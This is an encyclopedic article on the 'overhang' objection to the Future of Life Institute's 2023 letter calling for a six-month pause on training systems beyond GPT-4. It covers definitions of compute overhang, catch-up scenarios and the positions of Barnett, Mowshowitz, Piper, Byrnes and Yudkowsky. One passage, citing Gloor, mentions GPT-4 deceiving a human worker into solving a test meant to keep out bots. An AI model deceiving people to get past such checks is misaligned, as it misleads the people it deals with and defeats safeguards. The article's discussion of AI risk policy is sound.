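# The overhang objection in the debate over the 2023 AI pause letter

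## The pause letter and the meaning of overhang

The overhang objection is an argument against pausing the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Proponents point out that halting the training of new models would not stop chips from getting cheaper or researchers from finding better methods. When the halt ended, developers could catch up all at once, and the world would face one large advance instead of several smaller ones it could learn from. The objection came to prominence in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, published an open letter calling for such a halt.

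### The terms of the letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

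Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, and outside experts were to audit the work. The protocols were to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to help governments set up new regulators, liability rules and a system for tracking large pools of computing power.

The proposed pause left much unrestricted. The signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general, and they urged developers to keep making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and reliable. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that companies could keep using systems already on the market. Research on methods could therefore continue, and so could chip making, which the letter does not mention. The signatories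 asked governments to track large concentrations of computing power but proposed no limit on making or buying chips.

There is no obvious way to measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute answered that the total computation used to train a model is a good proxy for its power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. The letter was even vaguer about how the pause would end. The signatories presumably expected the new protocols to govern whatever came next, but they set no limit on the size of the first training run after the six months, and the overhang objection depends heavily on that size.

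### Training compute and what determines it

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions and multiplications. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI's near future. A compute limit is a rule that forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP. The threshold the institute suggested would have been one.

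How large a run a laboratory can afford depends on its budget and on price-performance, the amount of computation that a given sum of money buys:

largest affordable run = budget × price-performance

If chips deliver twice as much computation per dollar and the budget also doubles, the largest affordable training run grows fourfold. A ban on large runs does not directly change either factor, though it might weaken the demand that drives both.

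Algorithmic progress, by contrast, consists of improvements in method that give the same capability for less computing power. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, which looks for parallels outside AI, distinguishes a better design for the technology itself from a better supply of some input that makes the technology easier to improve. Either can stall while the other continues. Forecasters often combine computing power and algorithmic progress in a single quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Doubling both the training compute and the efficiency of the methods therefore quadruples effective compute.

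How much overhang a pause would create depends partly on how the letter is read. Under a compute limit set at GPT-4's level, a laboratory could apply each new method to runs of that size, and its models would keep improving by small steps. Read literally, though, the letter ruled out any model more powerful than GPT-4, however it was made, so better methods would pile up unused along with cheaper chips. The institute offered the compute limit only as an example and did not choose between the two readings.

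### What people meant by overhang

The term "overhang" predates the letter and used to mean something different. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short definition by a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a world in which the hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software. Owners of that hardware could start running the new software at once, so the first powerful system would soon have a great many copies. If the software instead comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a time. The group thought such an overhang was plausible. AI Impacts (2017) had estimated a 30% chance that hardware matching the human brain's computations per second, at a similar cost to a brain, was already available.

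*Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic, puts more emphasis on methods. It defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. In both definitions, a discovery in software sets off the change, and nobody needs to have held anything back.

In the 2023 debate, "overhang" usually meant the gap between the computing power developers could use for training and what they did use. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who wrote for AI Impacts, proposed a similar definition in *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023): an overhang exists to the extent that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". That September, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman widened the definition to cover any rapid increase in capabilities that leading laboratories could achieve if they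 wished to and the rules allowed it. He suggested measuring overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute, so a laboratory able to train with ten times the compute it currently uses has an overhang of one order of magnitude.

A pause on training is one of several things that can create an overhang of this sort. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay in favour of early and gradual progress, lists a moratorium on large training runs as a possible cause, along with sudden advances in computing technology and sudden increases in the money available to buy it.

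No definition of "overhang" won general agreement. When Stein-Perlman asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, their answers differed. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this concept useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the statement is almost always true and therefore uninformative. A commenter disagreed, arguing that it matters a great deal for strategy whether the field is one or two easy insights away from building such a system cheaply. Another commenter listed seven things they had used the term to mean, including the likelihood that researchers had missed easy improvements and the difference between the computing power needed to build a system and the power needed to run it. Stein-Perlman advised defining the term on every use or avoiding it.

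The ambiguity affects the argument about a pause. Ending a pause gradually could address the worry about a jump in training. It would help much less with the worry that a finished system will have a vast stock of chips to run on, since the stock keeps growing in the meantime. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 had needed about 10,000 graphics processors to train and about 8 to run. On those figures, the hardware from one training run could hold 1,250 copies of the finished model, with or without a pause. From here on, "overhang" means the gap between possible and actual training compute.

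### Three doublings or one jump

Suppose a laboratory would have trained its largest model with 1 unit of compute in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. A compute limit holds the laboratory to 1 unit until the fourth year and then lapses. Stein-Perlman described two simplified possibilities for what happens next, depending on how AI progress works. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and the laboratory catches up with it as soon as the limit allows. In the other, growth resumes at its old rate from where it stopped.

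| Year | Largest run, no limit | Limit, then full catch-up | Limit, then old rate of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 32 | 32 | 8 |

With full catch-up, the gap between what the laboratory could train and what it does train grows to twofold in the second year and fourfold in the third. By the time the limit lapses, the gap is eightfold, or 0.9 orders of magnitude, and the laboratory closes it in a single run. The 8-unit model arrives in the fourth year, as it would have without the limit. If growth instead resumes at the old rate, there is no jump, and the 8-unit model arrives two years late. Stein-Perlman expected the real outcome to fall somewhere between these two cases but did not know where. The letter's six-month pause is also much shorter than the halt in the example. At one doubling a year,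 it would open a gap of about 1.4 times, though estimates of the real figure varied.

Even if the laboratory ends up with the same 8-unit model in the same year, the route affects how much people can learn from weaker models first. Suppose that models become dangerous at 6 units. Without the limit, people have the 4-unit model for a whole year before anyone trains a dangerous one, so they can look for faults and test remedies on a fairly similar system. If the laboratory catches up fully after the limit ends, people go straight from a 1-unit model to the 8-unit one. If growth instead resumes at the old rate, they still get a year with the 4-unit model, but two years later. People who expected that outcome could therefore favour a pause for the same reasons that led others to oppose it.

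That year is an example of what writers on AI risk call crunch time, the last period before dangerously capable AI is deployed, when models close to it already exist and people can study them. In *Slowing AI: Crunch time*, Stein-Perlman says people often claim that time is more valuable in this period, but that the claim still needs examining. The case for it in *Cruxes for overhang* is that safety researchers then have more powerful models to work with and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like, and that new political opportunities may be open. Smooth progress would also give governments, auditors and standards bodies a chance to prepare.

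How much harm a jump does depends on where danger is assumed to begin. If it begins at 100 units, the jump from 1 to 8 does little harm, because the laboratory afterwards passes through 16, 32 and 64 at the ordinary pace and crunch time is as long as it would have been anyway. A jump does the most harm when it carries developers through the levels just short of danger. The limit also has a possible benefit, because while it lasts, researchers who would have been preparing larger runs could work on safety protocols, as the letter's signatories intended. Much of the disagreement is about how useful such work is without the more advanced models to test it on.

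People who worry about a jump fear that it would lead to a fast takeoff, a rapid or sudden rise in AI capabilities that leaves little time to notice and correct faults. The meaning of this term has also shifted. Commenters on *Taboo "compute overhang"* recalled that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, was concerned with how fast a system improves after it reaches human level, whereas the slow takeoff described by the AI researcher Paul Christiano begins before that point. An overhang created by a pause matters mostly for the period before human level.

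*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* offers one way to measure that stretch. It defines takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The paper's best guess is that training the more capable system takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. That is about thirteen doublings, and the jump in the example would cover three of them at once.

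### The argument before the letter

People had suggested that speed might be safer before anyone proposed a six-month pause. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, collected the reasons that people worried about AI had given her for not trying to slow it. She thought many of these reasons were poor and wanted slowing AI to be taken seriously as an option. One reason she found plausible was that building whatever can be built as soon as possible makes progress smoother. Smoother progress, the argument goes, makes it harder for one party to shoot ahead of everyone else and gain power. It also makes people less likely to trust a system that turns out to be far more capable than they had supposed.

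Grace added two arguments about timing. If safety research works better on more advanced systems, and people can only slow AI by a limited amount, it may be wise to save the slowing for later. And if there is an underlying curve of potential, such as a hardware budget that grows by a certain amount each year, pushing ahead now may force slower progress afterwards. Powerful AI would then arrive on the same date, but researchers would have informative models for more of the time before it. This is the full catch-up column of the table applied to speeding up rather than pausing, although Grace did not use the word "overhang". She knew of no decisive analysis of any of these points and thought they could go either way. She tentatively guessed that some near-term efforts to slow AI were worth making.

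OpenAI, which made GPT-4, did use the word "overhang". On 24 February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published the company's statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that AGI might come soon or late and that the takeoff after it might be slow or fast. Many at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was an early arrival with a slow takeoff. Shorter timelines seemed to them easier to coordinate around and more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

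Altman did not explain the phrase, and readers of *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong post that reproduces the whole statement, disagreed about it. One objected that if AGI came very soon, developers would still have plenty of room to increase their computing power, so the overhang would be large. Another took Altman to mean that after a ten-year delay, hardware would have improved so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader accepted that the argument made sense on this reading, but wanted to distinguish ten years of continuous work from ten years of stopped research followed by a quick finish, since only stopped research resembles a pause. A third commenter noted that Altman had since been raising money for chip manufacturing, which is odd if he was worried about too much available computing power.

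The pause letter used the same statement for the opposite purpose. It left out the remark about overhang and quoted a sentence in which OpenAI said that the leading developers might one day need to agree on a limit to how fast the computing power behind new models grows. The letter endorsed this and added: "That point is now." OpenAI expected coordinated slowing to be important "at critical junctures", which is consistent with moving quickly until one arrives. The company and the signatories disagreed about whether March 2023 was such a juncture.

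The letter drew criticism as soon as it circulated. On 29 March Stein-Perlman shared it in a post titled *FLI open letter* (2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. One commenter supported the letter on balance but recommended a sceptical thread by Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster who was among the first to use the overhang argument against the letter.

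## The first overhang objections to the letter, March and April 2023

Barnett made his case in two Twitter threads, one that readers were recommending by 29 March and another that had appeared by 7 April. Many people on the Effective Altruism Forum learned of the argument from summaries. Lizka Vaintrob, a forum user, posted long excerpts from the later thread under *Is it time for a pause?* (2023), an essay by Kelsey Piper, a journalist who wanted AI to slow down but had doubts about the letter. Vaintrob also used a GPT model to condense the March thread into eight points. JP Addison, another user, then summarised the later thread, and Barnett replied that the summary covered basically all his major points.

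### How a ban could lead to a jump

Barnett noted that AI progress has two sources, larger training runs and better algorithms. The signatories wanted to stop the large runs but not work on algorithms. Barnett expected companies to keep improving their algorithms during a ban, because this is lucrative and they can do the research on smaller models. He thought the largest experiments do not teach researchers vastly more than medium-sized ones, a claim Addison considered controversial. Stopping research on algorithms too would take draconian regulation with unpredictable effects.

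If a government banned large training runs and later lifted the ban, large companies could immediately train on a bigger scale than anyone had before, and the jump would be larger the longer the ban had lasted. Barnett thought the best hope for AI going well was smooth progress, which lets people test safety ideas on models that are each slightly more powerful than the last. After a jump, those ideas would have to work the first time. According to the excerpts under Piper's essay, Barnett thought progress was gradual mainly because companies could not quickly scale up their training runs by, say, a factor of a million, an obstacle that a long ban could remove.

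Barnett was also fairly optimistic about what would happen without a ban. If capabilities were advancing faster than safety work, he argued, GPT-2 should have behaved well, GPT-3 should have been subtly at odds with its users, and GPT-4 should have been completely out of control. In fact, GPT-4 did what users wanted more reliably than GPT-2, because OpenAI had put much more effort into making it do so. Barnett expected companies to care more about safety as their models improved. His expectation matters to the overhang argument because smooth progress is worth protecting only if developers use the intermediate models to fix faults.

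Some people had told Barnett that the jump could be avoided simply by keeping the ban forever or lifting it slowly. He accepted that either could work in theory but thought it very risky to rely on them, since a government might drop the ban suddenly for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In his example, a global war breaks out and the United States wants powerful AI quickly in order to win. He also expected the ban to be hard to lift in calmer times. People who feared the jump would try to extend the ban, which would widen the gap and make lifting the ban look even more dangerous.

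### What builds up while large runs are banned

Addison noticed that Barnett had not mentioned improvements in chips. Addison thought including them would strengthen the argument, because they lead to overhang as surely as algorithmic progress does and seem about as hard to stop.

The omission is more important than Addison suggested, because laboratories can use better algorithms even while compute is limited. Suppose that during a ban algorithms become twice as efficient and the largest affordable run grows fourfold. The laboratory applies the better algorithms to runs at the limit, so just before the ban ends its best model has twice the effective compute it had at the start. Afterwards the laboratory can train with four times as much compute and reach eight times the original level. The jump when the ban ends is a factor of four, the same as it would be with no algorithmic progress.

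The size of the jump therefore depends on budgets and price-performance. Algorithmic progress adds to it only if some methods help in large training runs but not small ones, or if the ban follows the letter's literal wording instead of a compute limit. Better algorithms would still make the model trained after the ban more capable in absolute terms, but researchers would already have seen them work in smaller models.

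Another early reply was that the gap predated the letter. On 29 March Gwern (2023), a pseudonymous writer on AI, asked an opponent on Twitter whether the overhang that a six-month moratorium would supposedly create was the one that "already exists". If companies could already have paid for much larger runs but had not, something other than the law was holding them back, such as cost or the time it takes to prepare a run, and it might still hold them back after a ban. But anyone who thinks the existing gap is dangerous has a reason not to widen it.

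In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Gloor (2023) worked out in May when an existing gap would matter. Gloor distinguishes a ramp-up phase, in which laboratories spend more and more on each record run, from a later phase, in which the leading laboratory already spends as much as it is willing to and runs grow mainly because computing gets cheaper. Large runs now can slow later progress only if transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world, arrives after the ramp-up. If it arrives earlier, laboratories will have plenty of room to increase their spending whether or not anyone has paused, and rushing now mainly brings its arrival forward.

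According to Gloor, an opponent of compute limits must therefore either be confident that transformative AI will not arrive during the ramp-up, or accept probable ruin if it does in return for better odds if it arrives later. Gloor thought that confidence was unwarranted and found the trade-off harder to judge, but argued that slowing down too late would be irrecoverable, while slowing down too early might still turn out fine.

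### Six months compared with several years

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote one of the first detailed replies to Barnett, *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. Mowshowitz agreed that overhang was a real concern if a pause lasted much longer and somebody then resumed, but did not think it applied to a six-month pause. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI could use the idle computing power on GPT-4, then train GPT-5 half a year late with almost six months of extra improvements, ending up with something like a "GPT-5.2". Even if the company caught up completely, it would skip only part of a generation.

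A simple calculation supports this. If the largest affordable run grows by the same factor every year, then

gap at the end of the ban = (yearly growth factor)^(length of the ban in years)

Even with tenfold growth a year, a six-month pause would create a gap of only about 3.2 times. Barnett's gap of six orders of magnitude would take six years to develop at that rate, and about twenty years at one doubling a year. A six-month pause would also change nothing for a laboratory that was not going to train a larger model in that time. Piper thought this was true of almost every laboratory except OpenAI.

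Barnett's worry about an abrupt end also depends on the length of the ban, because a large jump requires a ban that is both long and suddenly lifted. A six-month pause could easily end all at once, on a date everyone knows in advance, but little overhang would have built up by then, and even less if a war ended the pause early. A ban of several years could build up a large overhang, but governments would also have longer to arrange a gradual end. AI Impacts later listed how a limit ends among the main questions on which overhang depends.

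In his reply to Addison, Barnett wrote that even if a moratorium were lifted slowly, progress afterwards would be less incremental than if there had never been one. He added that justifying this would take a while and would probably need a mathematical model. His claim holds if the limit on training runs rises faster than the runs would have grown without a moratorium, for instance because companies press the government to let them catch up. If the limit rises only as fast as the runs would have grown, progress comes later but in steps of the usual size.

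Six months could turn into years if people kept extending the pause, as Barnett predicted. The signatories asked for "at least" six months, which left room for extensions, and one LessWrong commenter pointed out that supporters of an indefinite pause could therefore sign the letter. Another predicted that campaigners would keep asking for six more months until some other country won the race. However, the signatories first wanted a voluntary agreement, and Zvi counted at most four organisations capable of training a model more powerful than GPT-4 in the next six months. All of them would have to agree to each extension, probably under growing commercial pressure to resume.

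It is more plausible that a government would repeatedly extend a moratorium, but it is unclear whether fear of a jump would lead it to do so. A government that took the overhang argument seriously might lift the moratorium early, while the gap was still small.

### OpenAI's lead, the missing end rule and the budget of delay

Barnett's threads also raised other objections that people often repeated with the overhang one. One was that OpenAI would lose its lead during the pause. Barnett thought a single leading developer was safer than several close together, because the leader can slow down when it approaches dangerous AI without being overtaken. If rivals caught up during the pause, OpenAI would have more reason to cut corners on safety. Better algorithms would also keep making powerful models cheaper to train, so limits on scale might let new companies into the race. These effects could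 occur even if there was no jump when the pause ended.

Zvi was not at all confident that OpenAI was ahead in the ways that matter in the long term. He thought a six-month pause would not meaningfully weaken its position, and that if it did, "the lead wasn't worth much". The objection also assumes that OpenAI would fairly often choose to give up its lead at the right moment. Gloor agreed that more competition would be a drawback but thought people overstated how easily newcomers could catch up. Some compute limits would let the leading labs keep models that nobody else could legally match for years.

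Barnett also complained that the signatories had given no clear rule for ending the pause and no detailed plan for what would follow. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist working on AI safety at OpenAI, asked when it would ever be safe to resume scaling. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he wrote that followers of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at least had a coherent answer. They would resume when people understood AI systems deeply enough to explain mathematically why the systems would do nothing bad.

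Nobody expected to reach that point in six months. Zvi suggested a less demanding condition: highly robust checks showing that a new system was nowhere near being an existential threat. He was more worried that the letter specified too much, because it asked developers to be confident that a powerful system's effects would be positive before they built it, a standard that a new technology might never meet. The lack of a rule for ending the pause is a separate complaint from overhang, but it makes overhang more likely. A pause with a condition that nobody can meet will either last for years or end when somebody abandons the condition.

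Barnett also argued, as Grace had earlier, that only a limited amount of delay was possible and that it should be saved until systems are seriously dangerous. According to Addison's summary, he did not fear waiting too long, because he thought it would be obvious when AI was becoming dangerous. Zvi doubted that anyone would know when they were one step away from danger, and thought that early practice would make later agreements easier: "If you want coordination later, start with coordination now."

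Barnett replied to Addison that he had not meant to claim the budget was definitely fixed. He said it might not be, because delaying now could help people delay later. He kept the overhang argument in another form, saying that a pause now would leave more unused capacity, so people might be unable to move through the later stages as slowly as they were moving through the current one.

Gloor drew nearly the opposite conclusion from continuing algorithmic progress. Even if everyone recognised crunch time when it came, and limits on compute were perfect, better algorithms would eventually bring it to an end. The only way to gain more time would be to start slowing down somewhat earlier. Gloor also thought it plausible that crunch time had already begun, since policymakers had become receptive after ChatGPT came out and GPT-4 had deceived a human worker into solving a test designed to keep out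 bots.

Gloor also made a case for Barnett's side in the same note. He imagined a world in which somebody had spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3 many years before it appeared. Capabilities would be further ahead in that world, but safety researchers would have had a useful model to study for those years, and people might plausibly prefer that world. The comparison fails if the next increases in spending lead directly to transformative AI, because researchers would not have a long period to study the result.

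### Piper's worry about a larger run

Piper supported slowing down more than Barnett did. Her ideal was to make models slightly bigger, pause to evaluate them, and repeat this all the way to transformative AI. That would give Barnett the small steps he wanted and still take much longer than an unrestricted race. She thought the most important time to stop was when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans entirely obsolete, and that a pause in 2023 was mostly useful if it made that later, harder pause more likely.

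However, she feared that the six-month proposal could backfire. While OpenAI waited to train GPT-5, other laboratories might rush to train models of GPT-4's size. OpenAI would then feel more pressure to regain its lead and might attempt a larger training run than it had planned. Piper preferred a policy that burdened all developers, and was much more enthusiastic about outside audits before laboratories trained dangerous models.

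Barnett argued that the first run after a ban would be large because the company could afford more than before, while Piper argued that the company would have a stronger motive to use what it could afford. Her version can therefore apply to a six-month pause, in which chips hardly improve. It assumes that OpenAI has spare capacity, the existing gap that Gwern pointed to, and that rivals come close enough within six months to alarm the company. She presented the larger run as a possibility and did not estimate its size.

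Commenting on Piper's essay, Addison thought her point about fiercer competition was important and that a six-month pause was not worth making competition fiercer. Addison had some hope that the letter might help people recognise the problem together and work towards better long-term solutions, but like Piper was unsure in the end.

### Would a ban speed up research on methods?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to the letter for a different reason, first in a comment on LessWrong and then at more length in a set of questions and answers. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) doubted that large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4 would lead to transformative AI just by getting bigger. He thought that would take better algorithms, and that with them, training at GPT-4's scale or far below it might be more than enough. He estimated that the human brain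 does fewer calculations per second than a single good graphics processor.

On this view, a limit on scale would push researchers into the work that matters most, which is finding ways to get more capability out of the compute they are allowed. Byrnes concluded that a pause was probably good if transformative AI would closely resemble existing LLMs, but probably counterproductive if it would need something very different.

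Byrnes's concern differs from the overhang objection, although people who opposed the letter could hold both. Barnett's jump comes when the ban ends, while the harm Byrnes feared comes during the ban, from a system that might not need a larger training run. A permanent limit would prevent Barnett's jump, but researchers would still have a reason to look for better algorithms. If they found them, the result could be an overhang in the older, software-driven sense.

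It was uncertain how much research a ban would redirect. Byrnes suggested that working at the cutting edge would become cheaper, so a wider range of people could take part, and they would compete on algorithms instead of scale, without the distraction of giant training runs. On the other hand, AI tools for programmers and researchers would be worse than without a ban, companies might have less profit to reinvest, and some discoveries might come only from very large runs. Byrnes thought that algorithms would advance faster on balance, but was not very confident.

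One commenter leaned the other way, expecting current research, helped by improving AI assistants, to reach a dangerous new approach sooner than research redirected by a pause. Another, commenting on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, thought a pause would probably make things less safe because it would lead to "algorithmic and hardware overhangs". These were all guesses about how people would respond to an untried rule.

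Six months is probably too short for much of this to happen. Companies that expected to resume soon would have good reason to spend the pause preparing their next large run, and new research programmes take a while to start. A ban of several years would give them more reason to reorganise. Byrnes did not sign the letter but did not criticise those who did. His main proposal was to persuade researchers to stop publishing ideas that could lead to transformative AI, though he expected this to gain little time. In a June 2026 note on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he wrote that he basically stood by it, apart from the word "plateau".

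### Why people who accepted the objection could still support the letter

Vaintrob found Barnett's thread helpful but warned that it relied on assumptions people disputed, and linked to some direct pushback. Grace also wrote a largely point-by-point response to Barnett and, according to Zvi, was leaning towards signing the letter. Finn Hambly, replying to Vaintrob under Piper's essay, thought Barnett was right about the six-month pause. Hambly wrote that few people expected GPT-5 to be an existential threat, and that practice for later was not a good enough reason to pursue a bad policy. Hambly was also surprised that so many effective altruists supported the proposal when research on AI governance had so often warned against fuelling races.

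Some supporters thought the next model might be dangerous. Under Stein-Perlman's post about the letter, Greg Colbourn worried that GPT-5 might be able to make GPT-6 by itself and that the process could then run out of control. Another user put the chance of GPT-5 doing this at about zero. The disagreement affects how much an overhang matters, because if the next model could be catastrophic, delaying it may be worthwhile even if it is somewhat larger when it arrives.

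Many supporters cared more about the publicity than the pause. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on Piper's essay, thought the letter's main benefit was to raise public awareness and make AI safety something politicians and journalists could discuss without mockery, which was probably much more valuable than the pause could ever be. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Zvi's *On the FLI open letter*, who had seen the campaign from the inside, had hoped to make it widely known how many people were afraid of whatever came after GPT-4.

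Zvi also valued the pause almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent. He was happy that the letter existed, though in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* he later called that reaction a mistake. Supporters like him could accept everything Barnett had said about long bans, but they disagreed with him about whether a letter asking for a six-month pause would make a badly designed long ban more likely or help people prepare a better one.

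## How the letter's authors, AI companies and public critics argued, spring 2023

Outside the forums where people discussed Barnett's threads, overhang was a minor part of the argument about the letter. Critics more often complained that the letter neglected present harms, fed hype about AI, would let China catch up or called for something nobody could enforce. This is based on a few catalogues, interviews and public statements, not a count of every argument.

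Zvi compiled the broadest of these lists during the debate, with seven objections he considered reasonable and nine he considered weak. The seven included overhang, the poor record of regulation, the cost of government enforcement and the belief that AGI was far away. He also answered about a dozen critics by name, but discussed overhang only in his reply to Barnett. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Zvi called the "de facto opposition leader", warned about losing to China and about temporary government programmes becoming permanent. Zvi wrote for readers worried about AI risk, so his list probably makes overhang look more prominent than it was among the general public.

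*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative AI, says "virtually all" critics of the letter and of a later statement on extinction risk thought the signatories had neglected the problems AI was already causing. This is probably too sweeping, since Barnett and Cowen mainly objected to other things, but it fits what AI ethics researchers wrote at the time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist whom Zvi quoted, complained that the letter "repeatedly invokes speculative risks" and ignored the versions of those risks that were already hurting people.

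The overhang objection played a small role partly because it persuades only people who think that advanced AI could be very dangerous and that studying weaker models first would make it safer. Anyone who doubted the danger had simpler reasons to oppose a pause.

### The institute's FAQ and policy paper

Barnett had made his case on Twitter before the Future of Life Institute published its FAQ on 31 March. The institute answered ten questions, none about overhang. It replied to the charge of hype by writing that AI was already competitive with humans at many tasks and that no law of nature ruled out AGI. It also called present harms such as discrimination and misinformation deeply concerning, and said that people could work on both kinds of problem.

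The FAQ question closest to Barnett's concerns was whether a pause would let other countries catch up. The institute replied that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control, and that six months was too short for others to catch up. It could also have argued, as Zvi did, that six months was too short for much overhang to build up. But that argument works only if the pause ends after six months, and the institute wrote in the same FAQ that the necessary governance work would "undoubtedly take longer".

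On 12 April, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which made seven recommendations to governments. The paper does not address overhang either. The institute described the pause as lasting until laboratories had protocols to ensure their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which could take years. It also mentioned both things that build up during a pause, writing that "chip innovation and better algorithms will reduce the resources required in the future". From this it concluded only that training the most powerful systems would probably remain too expensive for all but the richest developers.

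The institute argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while policymakers caught up. By Barnett's argument, a pause would keep laboratories from carrying out larger training runs, but it would not stop growth in the size of the runs they could afford.

One of the seven recommendations might have reduced the danger of a jump. The institute wanted governments to grant access to large amounts of computing power only after a comprehensive risk assessment, and chips to alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. These rules would have outlasted the pause, so a laboratory planning an enormous first run afterwards would have had to assess its risks beforehand. But the institute proposed no limit on the size of that run, and the further a planned model is beyond existing ones, the more an assessment relies on guesswork.

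The paper also estimates that GPT-4 took about eight times as much training compute as the next largest model, and about seventy times as much as GPT-3. Both multiples are larger than the roughly threefold gap that a six-month pause would create if training compute grew tenfold a year.

### Yudkowsky's worldwide halt

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. In a TIME essay published on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger. He expected that if anybody built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would die.

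He called for an indefinite worldwide pause on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down all large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), track every GPU sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They would also set a compute limit and lower it over the years to offset more efficient algorithms.

Yudkowsky did not mention overhang, but a falling limit would affect it. The table compares a fixed limit with one that halves every year, assuming that algorithms become twice as efficient every year and the largest affordable training run doubles every year. All quantities start at 1.

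| After three years | Fixed limit | Falling limit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest legal run | 1 | 1/8 |
| Effective compute of the best legal model | 8 | 1 |
| Largest affordable run | 8 | 8 |
| Effective compute of the first model if the limit lapses | 64 | 64 |
| Size of the jump | 8 times | 64 times |

Unlike a fixed limit, the falling limit prevents models from improving while it lasts. If it suddenly lapses, though, developers reach the same new model from a much weaker starting point, so people have had less chance to learn from the models in between.

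Other parts of the proposal would make a lapse less likely or the jump smaller. The pause has no end date, so there is no scheduled return to large runs. If governments closed the clusters and tracked GPUs, laboratories would lack the machines for a large run and have much less reason to buy more, so the largest run they could afford would probably grow more slowly than in the table. But Yudkowsky did not ask governments to stop chip production. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay suspected that there were enough old GPUs for someone to build new training centres.

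Barnett feared that a government at war would drop a ban to win. Yudkowsky wanted governments to consider preventing extinction by AI more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and governments that really believed this would not resume training to win a war. But he admitted in a note two days later that he did not expect them to adopt his proposal.

Yudkowsky and Barnett also disagreed about how much people can learn from the small steps Barnett wanted to protect. Yudkowsky thought that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing, and that with superhuman AI "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". If he was right, a pause would lose little by giving up small steps, because they offer little protection. The website for a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares addresses the objection under the heading *Isn't it important to race ahead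 because of "hardware overhang"?* It says that racing ahead would be suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to make superhuman AI safe.

Yudkowsky estimated that learning how to build a safe superhuman system could easily take thirty years or more. If the largest affordable training run doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold in that time. His plan therefore depends on researchers learning this before anyone resumes training, without more powerful models to practise on. People who share Barnett's view of how safety research works would doubt that they could.

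### What supporters expected of six months

Zvi supported the letter even though he expected the pause itself to have very little effect on the pace of progress. He thought that six weeks would be too short to accomplish anything and that nobody would agree to six years.

Zvi valued the pause as a symbol and a precedent, and compared it to the tests that ARC, a safety research group, had run on GPT-4 before its release. ARC had tested a less capable version than the one OpenAI released, and OpenAI gave the model access to plug-ins less than two weeks after release. The tests would therefore probably have missed a real danger, but Zvi considered them useful practice for tests that would one day be essential. He added that good enough tests would be very hard to design, especially for large jumps in capability, so he worried about the overhang from a longer pause.

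Many of the letter's signatories did not expect a pause. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with publicly available addresses and to nearly every early signatory associated with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke personally with 21 signatories. Signatories without time for an interview could fill in an online form.

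Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and several thought it was unrealistic or the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that anyone who signed actually expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed the letter but "disagreed with almost every line" of it. The signatories mostly wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be more careful. Most did not share the fears of an apocalypse expressed in the letter and were more concerned about problems such as misinformation and job losses.

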